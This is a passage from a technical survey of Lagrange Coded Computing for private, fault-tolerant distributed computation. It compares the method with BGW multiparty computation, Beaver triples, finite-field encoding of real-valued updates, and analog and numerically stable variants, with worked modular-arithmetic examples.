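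*List-Decodable Coded Computing* (Soleymani, Ali et al., 2021) lets the decoder return a list of candidate answers instead of one. The server does a small part of the computation itself and uses the result to pick the right candidate. For large systems, this roughly doubles the number of workers returning false results that LCC can tolerate.

### When LCC is optimal

Yu and colleagues also proved that, in two cases, no comparable scheme can tolerate more. Both cases assume linear encoding, in which every share is a sum of blocks and random numbers, each multiplied by a constant.

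The first case covers multilinear functions, which are linear in each of their inputs, such as the product of two matrices. For these, LCC achieves the best possible trade-off between dropouts, false results and colluders. The second case covers every polynomial f, but only if nobody sends false results and the server also decodes linearly, by adding up results multiplied by constants. The field must also be large enough, which for arithmetic modulo p means p > deg f. The example with eight participants falls outside both cases because squaring isn't multilinear and one participant sends a false result.

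The proof shows that if a scheme needed fewer results, inputs with different answers would sometimes produce identical results. For example, with a linear function and fewer than K participants, there are more unknown blocks than shares, so some change to the blocks leaves every share unchanged.

Higher degrees follow by induction. Suppose a scheme without privacy can decode a multilinear f from any R results. Yu and colleagues choose values for the last input so that K − 1 participants receive 0 as their share of it. Those participants return 0 whatever the other inputs are, so their results are useless to the server. By varying these values, Yu and colleagues show that the other R − (K − 1) results must be enough to decode a multilinear function one degree lower. Each additional degree therefore requires at least K − 1 more results, which leads to LCC's threshold of (K − 1)·deg f + 1 for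 T = 0.

Requiring privacy against T colluders adds T·deg f to this bound. The colluders' shares are independent of the data, so for any data, some choice of the random numbers makes all T shares 0, and those participants' results become useless too. The bound extends to false results without a separate induction, because any scheme that tolerates S dropouts and A false results could tolerate S + 2A dropouts instead.

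To extend the bound to other polynomials, Yu and colleagues build a multilinear function out of f. For squaring, it is

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

A linear decoder that works for squares also works for this combination of squares, so squaring needs at least as many results as multiplication. The argument depends on the condition on the field because the combination is always 0 modulo 2.

When privacy is unnecessary and N is below K·deg f − 1, repetition does better than interpolation. The server gives each block, unencoded, to at least ⌊N/K⌋ participants (N/K rounded down), which works if S + 2A ≤ ⌊N/K⌋ − 1. For example, with 10 blocks and a polynomial of degree 3, LCC would need 28 results, so it cannot work with 20 participants. Repetition gives each block to two of them and tolerates one dropout. Yu and colleagues treat repetition as a variant of LCC, and their optimality theorem applies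 to whichever of the two is better. When T > 0, the corresponding variant uses Shamir's scheme to share each block within its own group of participants, but it never beats ordinary LCC.

### Functions of the whole vector

LCC evaluates f on each block separately, so a function that combines entries from different blocks needs a further step. Suppose the server wants the Euclidean norm of an update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The square root is not a polynomial, but the sum of squares within a block is, so participants can compute that sum on their shares. The server decodes one number per block, adds them up and takes the square root. For the blocks 4 and 7 in ordinary arithmetic, this gives √(16 + 49), or about 8.1. Adding the norms of the separate blocks would incorrectly give 11.

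For any nonlinear function h, it matters whether h is applied before or after adding. Suppose a calculation adds up contributions from the whole vector and then applies h to the total, as a neuron does with its inputs. If the first block contributes a and the second b, the correct output is h(a + b), while LCC gives h(a) and h(b). With h(x) = x², a = 4 and b = 7, the correct output is 121, but the two decoded values add up to 65. The missing 56 is the cross term 2ab, which can't be computed from either block alone.

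A designer can often avoid this by splitting the data differently. In their linear regression experiments, Yu and colleagues kept all the features of each training example in the same block, so the gradient is a sum of one term per block. Alternatively, participants can compute only the linear part, and the server can decode a and b, add them and apply h itself, but then the server learns a and b.

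LCC also applies the same f to every block. *Coded Computation of Multiple Functions*, by Kim, Kruglik and Kiah, allows different functions, including functions of several blocks such as X₁X₂. The inputs of each function are encoded on a separate polynomial, and each participant combines its results into a single answer. In their example, the server wants X₁¹⁰, X₂¹⁰, X₃⁷ and X₄² with one colluder and one liar. Running LCC separately for each function needs 23 participants and 38 downloaded results, while their method needs 25 participants and 25 results. Their *Verifiable Coded Computation of Multiple Functions* (2022) adds two ways to detect false results without extra participants.

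If the server needs only the sum f(X₁) + … + f(X_K), as for a gradient or a squared norm, LCC is no longer optimal. The optimality theorem covers only schemes that recover every term. *Harmonic Coding* (Yu and Avestimehr, 2019) uses an encoding that makes the unwanted terms cancel when the server combines the results. For T = 1, this takes K(deg f − 1) + 2 participants, instead of K·deg f + 1 for LCC. With ten blocks and squaring, that is 12 participants instead of 21, but all 12 must return correct results.

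Zhong, Kliewer and Ji (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Coded Polynomial Aggregation*, found a similar saving in a setting without privacy. For a weighted sum of polynomials of degree 2 or more, their method needs (deg f − 1)(K − 1) + 1 results, which is K − 1 fewer than LCC. The saving depends on choosing the participants' points to suit the weights, and the method uses complex numbers instead of a finite field. This method allows no dropouts. Their *Straggler-Aware Coded Polynomial Aggregation* (2026) allows them, but only if the designer specifies in advance which sets of participants might respond.

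### Coding costs and Generalized LCC

Each participant evaluates f once, on a share the size of one block. The server also encodes and decodes, and Yu and colleagues show that fast algorithms keep this work almost proportional to the amount of data. Encoding takes on the order of N·log²(K + T)·log log(K + T) operations for each position in a block. Decoding takes on the order of R·log²R·log log R for each position in a result, where R is the recovery threshold. If some results may be false, N − S replaces R.

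Their experiments on forty small Amazon cloud machines show how much time a low recovery threshold can save, although they did not include privacy protection or machines that returned false results. With K = 4 and a gradient of degree 2, the server needed only 7 of the 40 results. In one setting, a hundred steps of linear regression took 3.6 seconds with LCC and 24.4 seconds without coding, where the server had to wait for every machine. Each machine processed ten times as much data with LCC, so computing time rose from 0.2 to 1.9 seconds, but communication and waiting time fell from 24.1 to 1.7 seconds.

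The strongest competitor, which splits the gradient into two coded matrix–vector multiplications, was almost exactly as fast as LCC in that setting. On a dataset with far more examples than features, it took 57 seconds, compared with 4.5 for LCC, because it had to send much longer vectors.

The recovery threshold can limit the scheme when it must provide privacy and compute functions of higher degree. Zhu and colleagues' Generalized LCC lowers the threshold by giving participants more to store, compute and send. It divides the K blocks into G groups and encodes each group on its own polynomial. Every participant receives L values of each polynomial instead of one value of a single polynomial. Because T colluders hold L·T values of each polynomial, each polynomial needs L·T random blocks.

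Consider squaring four blocks with T = A = 1 and G = L = 2. The first group's blocks are at the points 1 and 2 on a polynomial u₁, and the second group's are at 3 and 4 on u₂. Each participant returns two values of

h(z) = u₁(z)²·(z − 3)(z − 4) + u₂(z)²·(z − 1)(z − 2).

At z = 1 the second term vanishes and h(1) = 6X₁², so the server divides by 6 to recover X₁². It recovers the other three squares in the same way. The polynomial h has degree 8, so the server needs 9 values if all are correct. One dishonest participant can send two false values, which raises the requirement by 4 to 13. Seven participants supply 14 values, which is enough, while ordinary LCC would need results from 11 participants. However, each participant receives four encoded blocks instead of one, applies f four times and sends back two results.

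Zhu and colleagues tested the trade-off by training five small image classifiers at once, with a gradient of degree 7 and T = 1. They simulated fifty participants on one computer and added artificial delays. In the short-delay setting, each participant was 0.05 seconds late with probability 0.4. In the long-delay setting, every participant had a random delay averaging 0.5 seconds. The table shows the results for handwritten digits.

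| | LCC | G = 1, L = 2 | G = 5, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants the server waits for | 36 | 22 | 12 |
| Encoding and decoding, short delays | 29 s | 43 s | 44 s |
| Sending data, short delays | 69 s | 170 s | 311 s |
| Computing and waiting, short delays | 545 s | 37 s | 86 s |
| Total, short delays | 643 s | 251 s | 440 s |
| Total, long delays | 6,333 s | 3,699 s | 1,715 s |

With short delays, about 30 of the 50 participants are on time in an average round. LCC needs 36, so it almost always has to wait for late ones, whereas a version that needs only 22 rarely does. Lowering the requirement further to 12 saves little time and adds a lot of communication. With long delays, waiting makes up most of the total time, so the version that needs the fewest participants is the fastest.

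A lower threshold also makes it possible to tolerate more colluders. When all fifty participants answer, LCC can protect this training task against at most 3 colluders, while Generalized LCC with G = 5 can protect it against up to 6. But G = 5 puts each of the five blocks in its own group, so each block has its own polynomial, as in Shamir's scheme, and every participant has to store as much data as the whole unencoded dataset.

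## Comparison with Shamir-based computation and the BGW protocol

In *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (1988), Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson showed that a group of participants can compute any function of their private inputs using shares from Shamir's scheme. Their protocol, BGW, encodes each secret in its own polynomial, while LCC encodes K blocks in one. BGW participants also exchange messages after a multiplication to reduce the polynomial's degree, while LCC lets the degree grow and requires more results at the end. Yu and colleagues compare LCC with a version of BGW that omits these messages, so their comparison mostly measures the first difference.

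### Multiplication in BGW

BGW has no server. Each participant has its own input and a private channel to every other participant, and the group writes the function to be computed as a series of additions and multiplications in a finite field. Each participant first secret-shares its input with privacy threshold T. The group then carries out the operations in order, and after each one every participant holds one Shamir share of the value just computed. At the end, they send their shares of the result to whoever is supposed to learn it.

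As with LCC, participants can add two secrets, or multiply one by a public constant, directly on their shares. Multiplying two secrets is harder. Suppose the polynomials g and h hide the secrets a and b, so that g(0) = a and h(0) = b. If each participant multiplies its two shares, it gets a value of the product g(x)h(x), which equals ab at 0. But the product has degree 2T, and further multiplications would raise the degree until N shares no longer determine the polynomial. The product is also not random because, as Ben-Or and colleagues point out, it always splits into two factors, which a random polynomial need not do.

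Gennaro, Rabin and Rabin, in *Simplified VSS and Fast-track Multiparty Computations with Applications to Threshold Cryptography*, solve both problems in one step. The secret ab is a weighted sum of the participants' products, with public Lagrange weights for the point 0. So each participant shares its product using a fresh random polynomial of degree T, then multiplies the shares it receives by the same weights and adds them up. The totals are shares of ab on a new polynomial of degree T.

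For example, take p = 11, T = 1 and three participants at the points 1, 2 and 3, whose Lagrange weights at 0 are 3, −3 and 1. The polynomials 4 + 2x and 7 + 3x hide the secrets 4 and 7. To share the products of their shares, the participants choose polynomials with slopes 1, 4 and 5.

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Share of 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
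| Product of the two shares | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Share of participant 1's product | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Share of participant 2's product | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Share of participant 3's product | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| New share | 2 | 9 | 5 |

Participant 2's new share is 3 × 7 − 3 × 2 + 5 = 20, or 9 modulo 11. The three new shares lie on the line 6 + 7x, whose constant term is correct because 4 × 7 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. The new slope, 7, is the weighted sum of the slopes 1, 4 and 5. If at least one participant outside the coalition picks its slope at random, the colluders can't predict the new slope, so the line reveals nothing about the old polynomials.

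The original protocol took two steps. First, every participant dealt shares of a random polynomial of degree 2T that is 0 at x = 0. Adding all of these to the products randomises every coefficient except the constant term ab. The participants then cut off the terms above x^T, which they could do because each new share is a fixed linear combination of the old ones. The randomising must come before the cut. In the example, the product polynomial is 6 + 4x + 6x², and cutting it off immediately would leave 6 + 4x. The coefficient 4 is 4 × 3 + 7 × 2 modulo 11, so it still depends on both secrets and both old slopes. Gennaro and colleagues estimate that their one-step version makes a BGW multiplication at least twice as fast.

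The participants need 2T + 1 products to find ab, so N must be at least 2T + 1. According to *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*, only multiplication causes this limit. If a trusted party did the multiplications, the rest of the protocol would be private for any T below N.

No other protocol with perfect privacy can avoid the limit for all functions. If one existed, two people could each simulate half the participants and compute whether at least one of their private bits is 1, without either learning more than the answer. Ben-Or and colleagues say this is impossible. If up to T participants may also send false values, the limit rises to N ≥ 3T + 1, the number of shares needed to correct T errors on a polynomial of degree T.

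Participants have to exchange messages to lower the degree, so the number of rounds grows with the number of multiplications that depend on one another. Ben-Or and colleagues note that participants can wait to lower the degree until it is about to pass N − 1. With N = 100 and T = 10, for example, they could compute the 64th power of a secret by raising their shares to the 8th power, lowering the degree from 80 to 10, and raising the new shares to the 8th power again. This would take one exchange, while squaring six times and lowering the degree after each of the first five squarings would take five.

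### The comparison by Yu and colleagues

In the version of BGW that Yu and colleagues use, participants never lower the degree. The server shares each of the K blocks separately with Shamir's scheme. Each participant applies f to its K shares and returns K results. The server then interpolates K polynomials of degree T·deg f, which takes T·deg f + 1 correct results for each. Yu and colleagues derive this number in their text, but their summary table gives deg f·(T + 1), which is too large by deg f − 1.

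The table below applies the corrected formula to squaring each entry of a million-entry vector, with K = 10 and T = 30.

| | One-shot BGW | LCC | Example: BGW | Example: LCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times each participant applies f | K | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Elements each participant stores | d | d/K | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Random elements | T·d | T·d/K | 30 million | 3 million |
| Correct results needed | T·deg f + 1 | (K + T − 1)·deg f + 1 | 61 | 79 |

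LCC needs 18 more participants than one-shot BGW in this example, but each does a tenth of the work, and the total work is lower. The server downloads 79 blocks of results with LCC and 610 with one-shot BGW.

*Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning*, a 2021 survey by Ulukus, Avestimehr and colleagues, also credits LCC with lower storage, communication and randomness. But its formula for the number of participants, (K − 1)·deg f + 1, omits T, so it is correct only when there is no privacy requirement. In this example it would give 19 participants instead of 79, fewer than the 30 colluders the scheme must withstand.

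### A system with 100 participants

Suppose N = 100, T = 30, S = 20 and A = 0. The server can count on 80 results, so LCC requires (K + 29)·deg f ≤ 79.

| Degree of f | Largest K for LCC | One-shot BGW | Multi-round BGW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Works with 31 results | Works |
| 2 | 10 | Works with 61 results | Works |
| 3 | None | Fails, since it needs 91 results | Works |
| 4 or more | None | Fails | Works |

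Lowering K raises the degree LCC can handle, but at K = 1 LCC is one-shot BGW and has the same maximum degree. To support a higher degree, the designer has to lower T, add participants or have the participants reduce the degree during the computation.

Multi-round BGW never needs more than 61 participants at a time, so up to 39 of the 100 could drop out. But that limit applies to the whole computation, because a participant who misses one exchange has no share of the new value and can't contribute to the next step unless the others help it catch up. The remaining participants also have to agree on whose products to use, since a new share is only valid if everyone adds up the same set. With LCC, a participant who has received its share only needs to connect once more, to send its result.

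### BGW with packed sharing

Most of LCC's advantage in Yu and colleagues' table comes from packing. One-shot BGW with packed sharing becomes LCC, so the factor of K and the difference in the number of participants both disappear.

The remaining alternative is multi-round BGW with packed sharing, in which the participants lower the degree of the sharing polynomial from 2(K + T − 1) to K + T − 1 after each multiplication. Each multiplication needs 2(K + T − 1) + 1 results, so in the system above K can be 10 whatever the degree of f. When f has degree 2, LCC allows the same K and saves a round of messages, but at degree 3 and above LCC can't run in that system.

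Fahim and Cadambe describe a similar trade-off in *Lagrange Coded Computing with Sparsity Constraints*. They compare their one-round variant of LCC with polynomial sharing, a method for matrix calculations that uses a round of communication for each multiplication. Their variant needs more participants for the same T.

Packing also reduces the communication needed for each multiplication. According to Goyal and colleagues, perfectly private protocols that process multiplications one at a time must send at least on the order of N elements for each one. Packed sharing avoids this bound by multiplying K pairs of numbers at once.

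In packed sharing, multiplying two sharings only multiplies blocks in matching positions, giving the product of the first blocks, the product of the second blocks and so on. To multiply a number in one block by a number in another, the participants first have to rearrange a shared vector without revealing it. Each new rearrangement requires its own pair of random sharings, and preparing these could account for most of the communication in earlier protocols. Goyal and colleagues reduced the communication for a rearrangement from the order of N² elements to the order of N, provided that the colluders make up at most a fixed fraction of the participants. A computation that applies the same f to every block, as LCC does, needs no rearrangement.

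### What the server learns from a product

Yu and colleagues define privacy only in terms of what participants learn. If the participants share their own updates and the server decodes a nonlinear function of them, the definition doesn't limit what the server learns about the updates.

As with the squares of 4 and 7, the server decodes a whole polynomial, not just the K results. In the squaring example with K = 10 and T = 30, the polynomial has 79 coefficients at each position, although there are only ten squares.

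With Shamir's scheme, these extra numbers reveal little about a single product if a and b are both nonzero. A server that factors g(x)h(x) finds g and h only up to a constant, so every pair of numbers with the right product stays as likely as before. But the server can usually tell when a and b are both 0, because the product polynomial is then divisible by x², which almost never happens when only one of them is 0 and p is large. Suppose a and b are two people's answers to a question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The product should show only whether both answered yes, but the polynomial also shows whether both answered no.

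LCC leaks more, because the unknown constant is the same for all K blocks. Take the earlier sharing of the blocks 4 and 7, u(z) = 3z² + 5z + 7 modulo 11, and a sharing of the blocks 2 and 3, v(z) = 2z² + 6z + 5. If participants multiply their shares, the server decodes

u(z)v(z) = 6z⁴ + 6z³ + 4z² + z + 2.

Its values at 1 and 2 are 8 and 10, the correct products modulo 11. If the server knew only these products, the first vector could be any of 100 pairs of nonzero numbers. But the polynomial is also

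6(z² + 9z + 6)(z² + 3z + 8),

and neither quadratic splits any further. One of them must be u(z) up to a constant. At the points 1 and 2, the first quadratic equals 5 and 6, and the second equals 1 and 7. So the server learns that the first vector is a multiple of either (5, 6) or (1, 7), which leaves 20 candidates. The true vector, (4, 7), is 3 × (5, 6) modulo 11. If the quadratics had split into linear factors, there would have been up to six ways to divide these between u and v, and the server would have learned less.

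The leak is harder to exploit when participants add up many products before they reply. To compute squared norms, for instance, each participant returns the sum of the squares of all the elements in its share. The server then decodes only 79 numbers, too few to solve for the million entries they depend on. But these numbers depend on more than the norm, so the perfect privacy that holds against colluding participants does not hold against the server.

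*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2024) identifies this leak in BREA, a federated learning protocol. In BREA, the server decodes the distances between pairs of updates from polynomials that are no longer fully random.

### Re-randomising the results

Participants can prevent the leak by masking their results. Before the computation, each participant deals shares of a random polynomial that has the same maximum degree as f(u(z)) and is 0 at all the data points β₁, …, β_K. Each participant then adds the mask shares it has received to its result. The masks don't change the recovery threshold or the values at the data points, so the server still decodes f(X₁), …, f(X_K). But the polynomial it sees is equally likely to be any polynomial within that degree limit that has those values, so it reveals nothing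 beyond them. This is the first step of the original BGW multiplication, adapted to K blocks.

The amount of data each participant has to send beforehand depends on the length of the results. If each participant returns a single number, as for a squared norm, it has to send only one element to each of the others. If it returns 100,000 squares, it has to send 100,000 elements to each of the 99 others, or 9.9 million in total, as many as it would take to share an update with a million entries.

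Goyal and colleagues describe a technique that greatly reduces the communication needed to generate masks. If 100 participants each deal one random sharing, adding the sharings gives one mask. Suitable fixed combinations of the same 100 sharings give 70 masks that all remain random to 30 colluders. Each participant then sends about 140,000 elements for the 100,000 squares instead of 9.9 million. This assumes that all participants follow the protocol, but allows colluders to pool what they learn.

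Resharing, as in Gennaro and colleagues' multiplication, hides the old polynomial and lowers the degree at the same time. With K blocks, each participant multiplies its result by its Lagrange weights for β₁, …, β_K and shares the K resulting numbers as the blocks of a new LCC sharing. In the example, the participant at the point 4 has the result 9 × 6 = 54, or 10 modulo 11. Its weights at 1 and 2 are 2 and 4, so it shares the blocks 20 and 40, or 9 and 7 modulo 11. When the five participants add up the shares they receive, they hold shares of the products, 8 and 10, on a random polynomial of degree 2. Three of these shares are enough to decode the products, instead of the five needed with the original polynomial.

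Resharing adds a round in the middle of the computation, because participants must compute their results before they can share them. It also lets a dishonest participant share a false value, which Xia and colleagues guard against in their protocol ByITFL. Each participant's communication grows in proportion to (d/K)·N³ + N⁴ in ByITFL, and to (d/K)·N + N² in ByzSecAgg, an earlier protocol that also re-randomises. But ByzSecAgg is secure only against attackers with limited computing power, and it reveals the distances between updates to the server.

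Sums don't need re-randomising, because adding shares of several updates also adds their random parts, and one random polynomial among them is enough to make the total random. This makes secure aggregation much simpler than other computations on shares.

### Beaver triples

Another way to multiply secrets is to do the hard part before the secrets exist. The method takes its name from Donald Beaver, who published it in 1991. A Beaver triple consists of two random numbers r and s and their product rs, all secret-shared among the participants. To multiply a and b, the participants reveal the differences a − r and b − s to one another. These tell them nothing about a and b, since r and s are random and nobody knows them. They then use the identity

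ab = rs + (a − r)s + (b − s)r + (a − r)(b − s).

The two differences are now public constants, so each participant can compute its share of the right-hand side from its shares of r, s and rs. With a = 4, b = 7, r = 9 and s = 3 modulo 11, the differences are 6 and 4, and rs is 5. The sum is 5 + 6 × 3 + 4 × 9 + 6 × 4 = 83, which is 6 modulo 11, as before.

In the unpacked version, the degree stays at T. The shares of rs also add fresh randomness to the result, so it needs no further masking before decoding. The participants still need a round of messages for each layer of multiplications. They also need a new triple for each multiplication, because revealing both a − r and a′ − r would expose the difference between a and a′.

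If the participants produce the triples themselves with BGW multiplication, the method doesn't reduce total communication, but it moves much of the work to a time when they are idle. A trusted dealer or a cryptographic protocol can supply triples even when T is N/2 or more, where BGW multiplication doesn't work.

Goyal and colleagues extended triples to packed sharing, with K up to (N − T + 1)/2. If N = 100, T = 30 and nobody drops out, K can be as high as 35 for a function of any degree. With the same parameters, LCC allows a K of at most 20 at degree 2 and 4 at degree 3, and it doesn't work at degree 4 or higher. In exchange, the participants in the packed scheme have to store triples and other random sharings in proportion to the number of multiplications.

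### Choosing a scheme

For sums and other linear functions, a designer can use LCC, or equivalently packed sharing, with K as large as dropouts and false results allow. These functions need neither triples nor messages to lower the degree. The limit N ≥ 2T + 1 doesn't apply to them, so privacy can hold even if a majority of the participants collude.

For functions of degree 2 or 3, LCC suits systems with many participants, a small T and slow or unreliable connections, because participants reply only once. This advantage is greatest when the server owns the data, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments, because the participants then never have to communicate with each other. If the participants own the updates, they still need private channels to share them with one another, and they should add masks before the server decodes anything nonlinear.

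Multi-round BGW is better than LCC for functions of high degree and for coalitions of nearly half the participants. For a function of degree 8 with T = 30, LCC needs at least 241 participants even without packing, while BGW needs 61 and three rounds of multiplication. Packing makes BGW more efficient when the computation applies the same operations to many entries, but each additional block requires two more participants. With exactly 2T + 1 participants, K must be 1, and the scheme is BGW with ordinary Shamir shares.

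Beaver triples make sense when the participants have time to prepare but need the answer quickly once the inputs arrive. In federated learning, a fixed group of servers could prepare triples between rounds. Phones are a poor fit, because a different set of them takes part each round and many disconnect before the triples can be used.

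## Turning real-valued updates into field elements, and variants that avoid it

The schemes described so far compute with whole numbers modulo p, but the entries of a model update are real numbers, many of them small or negative. Participants must convert them before sharing, and the server must convert the result back. The conversion adds rounding errors and requires p to be above a minimum size, and this minimum grows quickly with the degree of the computation. Some variants of LCC work with real or complex numbers instead, but they give up perfect privacy.

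### Scaling, rounding and negative numbers

Each participant multiplies its entries by a scale factor q and rounds the results to whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest whole number can cause systematic errors. Suppose q = 1,024 and 100 participants all have an entry of 0.0003. Scaling gives 0.307, which every participant rounds to 0, so the server decodes a sum of 0 instead of 0.03.

Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, use stochastic rounding in their protocol ByITFL, which means choosing at random between the two neighbouring whole numbers. For an entry x, let m be the largest whole number that is not above qx, and let r = qx − m be the remainder. The participant rounds up to m + 1 with probability r and down to m with probability 1 − r. The average outcome is

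m(1 − r) + (m + 1)r = m + r = qx,

so the rounding is unbiased. In the example, about 31 of the 100 participants send 1 and the rest send 0, and the decoded sum is close to 0.03.

The variance of a single rounding is r(1 − r), which is at most 1/4. Participants round independently, so the variances add, and the standard deviation of the error in a sum of N updates is at most √N/2 steps of size 1/q. For the average, it is at most 1/(2√N) steps, so the error shrinks as more participants join.

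A negative number −a becomes p − a, so the upper half of the field represents negative numbers. To recover real values, the server subtracts p from any decoded number above (p − 1)/2, then divides every result by q.

For example, let p = 65,521, the largest prime below 2¹⁶, and consider an entry of −0.012. Multiplying by 1,024 gives −12.288, which the participant rounds to −12 with probability 0.712 and to −13 with probability 0.288. Suppose it gets −12 and shares 65,509. Two other participants have the entries 0.0345 and −0.029, round them to 35 and −30, and share 35 and 65,491. The three numbers sum to 131,035, which is 65,514 modulo p. This is above 32,760, so the server subtracts p and gets −7. Dividing by 1,024 gives −0.0068, while the true sum is −0.0065.

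### How large the field has to be

Shares wrap around all the time, which is harmless because arithmetic modulo p is exact. Only the final result has to fit into the field. If no entry is larger than M in absolute value and qM is a whole number, the rounded entries lie between −qM and qM. A sum of N updates then lies between −NqM and NqM. This range contains 2NqM + 1 whole numbers, and each needs its own field element, so

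p ≥ 2NqM + 1.

With N = 100, M = 1 and q = 1,024, p must be at least 204,801, which takes 18 bits. A prime just below 2³² allows 1,000 participants and a q of about two million, so sums fit easily.

If p is too small, the result can be wrong. Suppose 40 participants each have an entry of 0.9 and use the prime 65,521 from the example. The sum, 36, becomes 36,864 after scaling. This is above 32,760, so the server reads it as −28,657 and decodes −28.

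Multiplication needs much more room, because the product of two scaled entries is scaled by q². ByITFL computes a weight for each update and adds up the weighted updates. The weight is a polynomial of degree τ in the dot product between the update and a reference update from the server, both scaled to length 1. To avoid wrap-around, Xia and colleagues require

p ≥ 2Nd^τ·q^(2τ+1) + 1.

The bound follows from multiplying the largest possible values:

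1. Each scaled entry is at most q, so each of the d products in the dot product is at most q², and the dot product is at most dq².
2. Its τ-th power is at most d^τ·q^(2τ).
3. Multiplying by an entry of the update adds another factor of q.
4. Adding up N participants' results adds a factor of N, and allowing for negative results doubles the range.

Xia and colleagues' experiments use N = 40, q = 1,024 and τ = 3. For an update with a million entries, p would then need 137 bits, compared with 17 bits for adding the updates. Each additional degree multiplies the bound by dq², which adds about 40 bits. p would therefore need 57 bits for τ = 1, 97 for τ = 2 and 256 for τ = 6, the degree of an earlier polynomial they replaced.

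A 64-bit processor can multiply two field elements in one step if p is below 2³², because the product fits in 64 bits. A 137-bit element takes up three 64-bit words, so multiplying two such elements takes nine word multiplications, followed by a reduction modulo p. Sending a 137-bit element also takes 18 bytes, compared with three for a 17-bit element.

The bound is pessimistic because a vector of length 1 cannot have a million entries all close to 1. After scaling and rounding, its length is at most q + √d, or about 2,024, so the dot product is at most about 4 million instead of a trillion. With this limit, 83 bits are enough for the weighted sum.

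But ByITFL needs a larger p than the condition guarantees. The coefficients of its polynomial are fractions such as 0.469, so they must be scaled too. The server also learns only the quotient of two totals modulo p, which is different from ordinary division. For example, 5/7 = 7 modulo 11. The server can recover the ordinary fraction unambiguously only if p is larger than twice the product of the largest possible numerator and denominator, which roughly doubles the number of bits.

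A scale factor of 1,024 is also coarse for such a long vector. In a vector with a million entries and Euclidean norm 1, a typical entry is about 0.001, or roughly one step, and the rounding error is typically 0.4 steps. Raising q to 2¹⁶ would make the rounding error much smaller relative to the entries, but it would add 42 bits to p because the required size of p grows with q⁷.

Beaver triples keep the degree of the sharing polynomial low, but the secret values grow as much as they would without triples. Xia and colleagues therefore state the same condition on p for LoByITFL, the version of their protocol that uses triples.

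### Gaussian noise instead of uniform random blocks

Real-valued variants don't need q or p, but they cannot hide a secret perfectly because no uniform distribution exists over all real numbers. They usually draw the random blocks from a Gaussian distribution much wider than the range of the data. The distribution of a share is then almost the same whatever the data are, but a large share still makes a large secret slightly more likely.

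The leakage is easiest to calculate for a single entry X and a single noise value Z with standard deviation σ. If the share is aX + bZ and P is the mean square of X, the share reveals at most

½·log₂(1 + a²P/(b²σ²)) bits

about X. With a = b = 1, P = 1 and σ = 1,000, this is about 0.0000007 bits. Over an update with a million entries, it can add up to 0.7 bits, and sharing related data again leaks more. Exact LCC leaks nothing to T colluders, however often participants use it.

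Increasing σ tenfold cuts the leakage by a factor of 100 but reduces accuracy. A standard 64-bit floating-point number stores about 16 significant digits. If the noise is 1,000 times as large as the data, it takes up three of those digits, or six after squaring.

### Analog LCC

*Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr, 2020) keeps LCC's encoding polynomial but places its points in the complex plane. The participants' points are evenly spaced on the unit circle, and the points for the K data blocks and T random blocks are evenly spaced on a second circle. The random blocks contain complex Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/√T. Each share takes twice the space of a real-valued share of the same length because a complex number consists of two real numbers.

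Soleymani and colleagues bound the information that T colluders can gain about the K entries at one position. When the noise is much larger than the data, the bound is proportional to (M/σ)². It is about 10⁻²⁰ bits in one calculation with K = T = 4, M = 10¹⁰, σ = 10²³ and a second circle of radius 1.5.

Ordinary 64-bit numbers could not achieve this for a function of degree 2, because they hold only about 16 digits. The noise is 10¹³ times as large as the data, so its square is 10²⁶ times as large as the squared data. In their accuracy experiments, Soleymani and colleagues used σ = 10⁶ for data with standard deviation 1. That would make the leakage bound at least 10¹⁴ times larger, but still small, at very roughly a millionth of a bit per position.

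The experiments computed XᵀX for a data matrix X with 100 columns and between 10,000 and 100,000 rows, using K = 5, T = 3 and N = 15. The relative error was about 0.003% with a second circle of radius 1.1, 0.05% with radius 1.5 and 2% with radius 2. The error hardly changed with the number of rows.

A larger second circle improves privacy but makes decoding less accurate. The server interpolates a polynomial of degree 14 from points on the unit circle, then evaluates it on the second circle. Evaluating it there multiplies any error in the highest coefficient by the fourteenth power of the second circle's radius. That factor is about 4 for a radius of 1.1 and 16,384 for a radius of 2.

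In the same experiments, LCC with 64-bit integers and primes of 25 to 28 bits worked up to a certain number of rows and then failed abruptly. The participants reduced their results modulo p only at the end, so reducing more often or using longer integers could raise the limit. But Soleymani and colleagues' bounds imply that longer words improve accuracy more with Analog LCC. For a function of degree 2, halving the error takes six or seven more bits per word with LCC and only one with Analog LCC.

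Like LCC, Analog LCC can only compute polynomials, and it needs the same number of results.

### Numerically stable LCC

Missing results make real-valued decoding harder because the server must interpolate from points that are no longer evenly spaced. The condition number measures how much a calculation can magnify a small relative error in its input. If the server writes the polynomial in powers of x and uses real points, the condition number grows exponentially with the number of results.

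*Numerically Stable Polynomially Coded Computing* (Fahim and Cadambe, 2019) avoids this by using Chebyshev points and Chebyshev polynomials. The participants' points are cos((2i − 1)π/(2N)) for i = 1 to N, which lie between −1 and 1 and are closest together near the ends. The server writes the polynomial as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials instead of powers of x. High powers of x have similar shapes between −1 and 1, so rounding errors make them hard to tell apart, while Chebyshev polynomials differ clearly. With S spare participants, the condition number grows at most in proportion to N^(2S).

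They tested the idea on a related code for multiplying matrices, leaving out every possible set of three participants in turn. The table shows the largest relative error.

| Participants | Powers of x | Chebyshev polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000000005 |
| 50 | 8,600 | 0.0000000013 |
| 150 | 39 million | 0.00000078 |

With 50 participants, the older method's worst error was thousands of times as large as the correct answer. The stable method was more accurate with 150 participants than the older one was with 30.

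Analog LCC has a comparable guarantee. With S spare participants, its condition number is at most of order N^(S+6), so for a fixed S both bounds grow only polynomially with N.

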